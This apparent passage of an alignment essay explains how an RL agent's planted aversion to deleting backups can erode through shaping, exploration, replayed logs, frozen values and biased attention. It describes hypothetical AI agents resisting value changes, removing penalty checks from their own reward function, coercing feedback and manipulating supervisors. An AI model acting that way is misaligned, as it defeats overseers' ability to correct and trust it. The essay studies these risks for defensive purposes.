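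$$\sum_t \alpha_t=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2<\infty .$$

The first condition lets the updates overcome any starting value, and the second makes random variation in the rewards average out. The starting values don't affect the limit, and *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* (2021) assumes only that they are rational numbers. The fixed step of 0.1 breaks the second condition, but this does no harm here because the reward is always 1. A step of 1/(n + 1) at the nth update satisfies both conditions. The value is then the average of the starting value and all the rewards so far, so the aversion disappears even sooner, at the 11th update.

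Designers might instead try adding a penalty to the reward. In *potential-based shaping*, a method from Ng and colleagues that stops an agent from gaining by going in circles, designers give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the potential is 0 while the backups exist and −10 once they are gone. Deleting them reduces the agent's reward by 9.9 points, but the shaping then adds 0.1 points at every later step. After discounting, these additions total exactly 9.9 points and cancel the penalty.

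Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such a penalty amounts to a different starting value. A learner that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to its values in each state, provided both have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between values, because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged even without the equivalence.

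Shaping has no lasting effect on what an agent learns to do. This makes it safe to add, since it can't permanently distract the agent from its task, but it also means a shaping penalty won't keep protecting the backups. A lasting penalty has to be part of the real reward or come from a rater that isn't trained on that reward.

These theorems are about values stored in a table. A neural network stores many values in the same weights, so rewarding an agent for deleting temporary files could also raise the value of similar actions, such as deleting backups. The agent's negative rating of deleting backups could then weaken even if it never deletes one.

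### When the agent never tries the action

The convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action. An agent that always takes its highest-rated action will never delete a backup while it has a better-rated option, so that action's value stays at −10. This protects a planted aversion, but Wiewiora describes the same effect as a drawback. When starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find its goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

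Exploration weakens it. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common method in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-rated action otherwise. With five possible actions and ε = 5%, the agent deletes backups about once in 100 decisions, so the 23rd deletion comes after about 2,300 decisions.

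The agent in the shopkeeper example chose actions with probability proportional to e raised to their score. If the only alternative is worth 0, the first deletion takes about 22,000 decisions on average. Each deletion raises the value, which makes the next one more likely, so the other 22 take only about 12,000 decisions altogether.

The agent may lose its aversion without deleting anything itself. Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means it can learn the value of the best behaviour from experience that some other behaviour produced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that even fully random behaviour is enough. The firm's agent could therefore learn from the logs of an administrator who once cleared out old backups. If it replays stored experience, replaying one record 23 times has the same effect as 23 deletions.

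Imagined experience can also wear away an aversion. SafeDreamer, for example, practises in episodes that its world model generates. If the firm's agent did this and its world model predicted a lower bill and no harm, imagined deletions would wear away its aversion before the first real deletion. Avoiding an action protects its rating only if designers also control what the agent learns from logs and imagined episodes.

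An agent can also lose an aversion that it extended to new cases by itself. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a person who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. Evolution could build a brain that detects a visible spider and gives a negative reward, but that brain could not directly detect a spider the person merely knows is nearby. If only visible spiders triggered the penalty, the value function would at first rate the two situations similarly. It would soon learn that the unseen spider brings no penalty, and closing one's eyes would feel like a solution. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because the thought of a spider can itself trigger a negative reward. An agent that loses points only when staff complain could likewise start out avoiding unnoticed losses and later learn that they don't lose it any points.

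### Freezing the ratings

Designers might be able to protect an agent's aversion by switching off the learning that changes its desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) distinguishes this kind of learning from the kind that changes beliefs. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what someone believes, while trying a new activity and enjoying it changes what they want. The agent would still have to keep learning about the world to be useful.

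The reason to stop updating the ratings is that the updates bring an agent's desires closer to its reward function, including the mistakes in it. If the reward depends on human feedback, the agent may learn to force people to give good feedback. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*. But stopping the updates risks *under-sculpting*, in which no reward corrects ratings that misgeneralise, so the agent keeps them.

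Stopping early is enough only if the agent learns the intended value before the unintended one. Byrnes doubts it would, because he expects an agent to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them.

Freezing the agent's values completely would also prevent useful steps from acquiring value of their own, which might make the agent less capable. Byrnes thinks the loss of capability depends on how much the agent relies on learned habits and how much it can work out by planning. He therefore considers more selective limits. Designers could let most values change but keep them all much weaker than the one they planted.

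Human compassion may involve a selective limit of this kind. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would know, and the aliens are too far away to affect anyone on Earth. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. In his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when people are present and doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. An AI rewarded only for visible behaviour would lack this response and would keep learning that breaking rules in secret brings reward.

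By 2026 Byrnes thought he had overstated the role of freezing. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he attributes the refusal mainly to a reward that responds to the right thing, namely the belief that the aliens are happy. He writes that freezing alone leads to phobias and risk aversion.

A phobia shows how an aversion can survive any amount of experience. Someone with a fear of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid, because the fear itself registers as a bad outcome. In the backup example, this would mean replacing the reward of 1 with the reaction the agent already expects:

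$$-10+0.1\,\big(-10-(-10)\big)=-10.$$

The error is zero, so the rating does not change. This would permanently protect the backups, but it would also make permanent a mistaken aversion to deleting idle test servers.

A frozen value can also stop affecting the agent's choices when its concepts change. Suppose the firm moves to the storage system in which hundreds of backups share blocks of data, and the agent starts to think about blocks instead of backup files. The old concept may still have its value of −10, but the agent's new plans no longer involve it. Byrnes suggests that new concepts might start out neutral, which would leave the agent indifferent. The agent might also form preferences almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

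He thinks people underestimate this problem because the concept of "human flourishing" misleadingly seems easy to extend to new cases. When people decide whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they partly ask themselves whether it seems good. An agent without human moral instincts would have only its old associations to go on.

One reader objected that Anthropic's Claude models can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral situations. Byrnes had partly anticipated this, noting that internet text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so strange futures are not really new to a language model. The reader also doubted that innate instincts explain as much of human morality as Byrnes supposes, because for most of history people lived alongside slavery without objecting to it. If the reader is right, much of morality comes from culture and reasoning,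 which an AI could also learn.

Frozen agents would also be harder to predict. Designers can study a reward function and ask which strategies it would favour, but the values of an agent that stopped updating partway would depend on the order in which it learned things, and perhaps on the random numbers that started its training.

### Agents that edit their own values

An agent that understands how it learns can try to control the process. For example, Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and the reward from smoking might change what he wants. He calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. An AI could use more direct methods, such as lowering its own learning rate, canceling updates before they take effect, or building a successor with different learning code. Whether this is good for the firm depends on the values the agent is protecting.

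Byrnes considers such resistance a very strong default for agents that care about the distant future. Someone leading a long project to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. But Byrnes doesn't think resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their values as part of growing wiser, and some seek them out.

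Agents can act to protect or change their own preferences because they have preferences about those preferences. In Byrnes's design, a thought about one's own values gets a valence like any other thought. Parents who expect nihilist philosophy to stop them caring about their children have a reason not to read it. Someone with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, to bring their rewards into line with what they want for themselves.

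The wording of such a thought could matter a great deal, because this kind of agent rates descriptions. "Stop caring whether the firm can recover its records" and "Get over my reluctance to clear out storage" both describe raising the same value from −10 to 0, but the first would score badly and the second might score well. Judging the edit by present ratings protects the aversion only if the agent keeps in mind what the aversion is for.

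An agent may also delete a penalty that it has never experienced. Suppose the reward function subtracts 1,000 points if the firm permanently loses its customer records. This has never happened, so the penalty has never lowered the value of anything. Byrnes points out that in most agents that learn from reward and plan with a world model, such a component doesn't affect what the agent currently wants. If checking for lost records uses computing time, deleting the check might save half a point, and none of the agent's current ratings would count against doing so. If the records were later lost, the reward function would no longer subtract anything.

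Even an observation-utility agent could do this, since its current goals don't yet include avoiding the loss. The danger is greatest for rare disasters, which designers can't let an agent learn from directly. Designers could trigger the penalty in simulated episodes first, so that the agent learns to avoid the disaster before it can edit its reward function.

### Believing that a harmful plan is harmless

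An agent could keep its aversion to harm and still carry out a harmful plan if it came to believe the plan was harmless. It should have no reason to deceive itself this way on purpose. Byrnes points out in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) that someone who loved the moon would not respond to a threat against it by choosing to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle on the ceiling, because they care about the real moon, which would still be in danger. One reader replied that humans deceive themselves like this all the time.

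A world model that learns by prediction can't adopt a belief just because it is pleasant. Someone who hopes for a full wallet finds out the truth by opening it. But valence affects what an agent chooses to look at and think about, so the agent can fail without meaning to. Byrnes gives the example of someone working out how to open a coconut. The thought of the open coconut is appealing, so it stays in mind and makes it easier to continue. An engineer looking for ways a new design could fail has to keep an unappealing thought in mind, and is tempted to stop.

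The averaging model of valence shows how this could affect the firm's agent. Suppose a lower bill has a valence of 9, lost data −10 and the act of deletion 0.

| Question the agent considers | Valence | Valence if lost data is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| How would deleting the backups lower the bill? | (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| How would deleting the backups lose data? | (0 − 10)/2 = −5 | (0 − 100)/2 = −50 |

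The agent pursues the first question and drops the second. Making lost data seem worse makes the second question even less appealing, so a stronger aversion to harm could leave the agent less likely to discover which plans are harmful. If it never works out how Plan B would lose the data, it might underestimate the probability of harm enough to choose B.

Valence may also affect beliefs more directly. Byrnes thinks the brain treats liking or disliking something as evidence about what kind of thing it is. An agent that finds Plan B appealing might therefore classify it as a clean-up rather than a loss of data. In a study by Finucane and colleagues (2000), persuading people that a technology had large benefits tended to make them rate its risks lower. Byrnes suspects that some of them were just judging whether the technology was good overall. He adds that the inference is sometimes reasonable,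 since good qualities often go together.

Experience corrects some of these errors. People rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. They deceive themselves more often about politics, where a false belief usually doesn't harm them directly. Losing a backup is closer to the political case, since the harm may come months later and fall on someone else.

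### Separating what is true from what is good

Byrnes proposes training an agent's beliefs on whether its predictions come true, and only its choices on reward. *Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) gives an example of what could happen otherwise. Ned is camping in the Australian outback when he hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If his whole brain then changed to make such bad experiences less likely, he would become less keen on camping there, which is useful. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or to recognise a spider when he sees one.

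If the firm trained every part of its planner to earn more reward, the planner could improve its score by underestimating harm. The firm should instead train the harm predictor to match actual losses, with no reward for predicting smaller ones. The predictor can still forecast rewards, as long as it is trained to be accurate and not to make the rewards higher.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) suggests that some division between learning to predict and learning to judge actions may be unavoidable. The outcome shows what a wrong prediction should have been, but a disappointing reward doesn't show the agent which of its actions was to blame or what another action would have earned. The agent therefore has to learn to predict first, and can then use its predictions to judge its actions.

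Demski also finds the division unsatisfying. An agent with limited computing power has to decide what is worth predicting, and that depends on its goals, which the division was supposed to keep out of prediction. An agent devoted to a single goal might also have a reason to interfere with a part that pursues accuracy instead. Byrnes answers that agents with separately trained parts can be stable. He says he wouldn't rewire his own senses to seek reward even if he could, because he wants to understand the world.

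Even with separate training, the agent still chooses which evidence to look at. Byrnes guesses that there is no practical way to remove this influence completely, and that an agent would have to learn habits of checking its beliefs, as people do. One reader proposed code that would use different ratings when the agent is looking for problems and when it is deciding what to do. Byrnes had little confidence in this, because real planning often mixes the two.

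Organisations deal with the problem by appointing a *red team*, a separate group whose job is to make a plan fail, so finding a flaw appeals to its members. The firm could give this job to a second model and reward it for showing how a plan would lose data. To discourage false alarms, the firm could give the reward only when the loss also occurs in a test copy of the system.

Byrnes suggests a similar separation for what an AI tells people. If an AI designing a solar panel chooses its words to earn the reward for a better panel, it may manipulate its supervisors into letting it continue. He would give the part that chooses the words a separate reward for clear and honest communication, though he has no specific plan for doing this.
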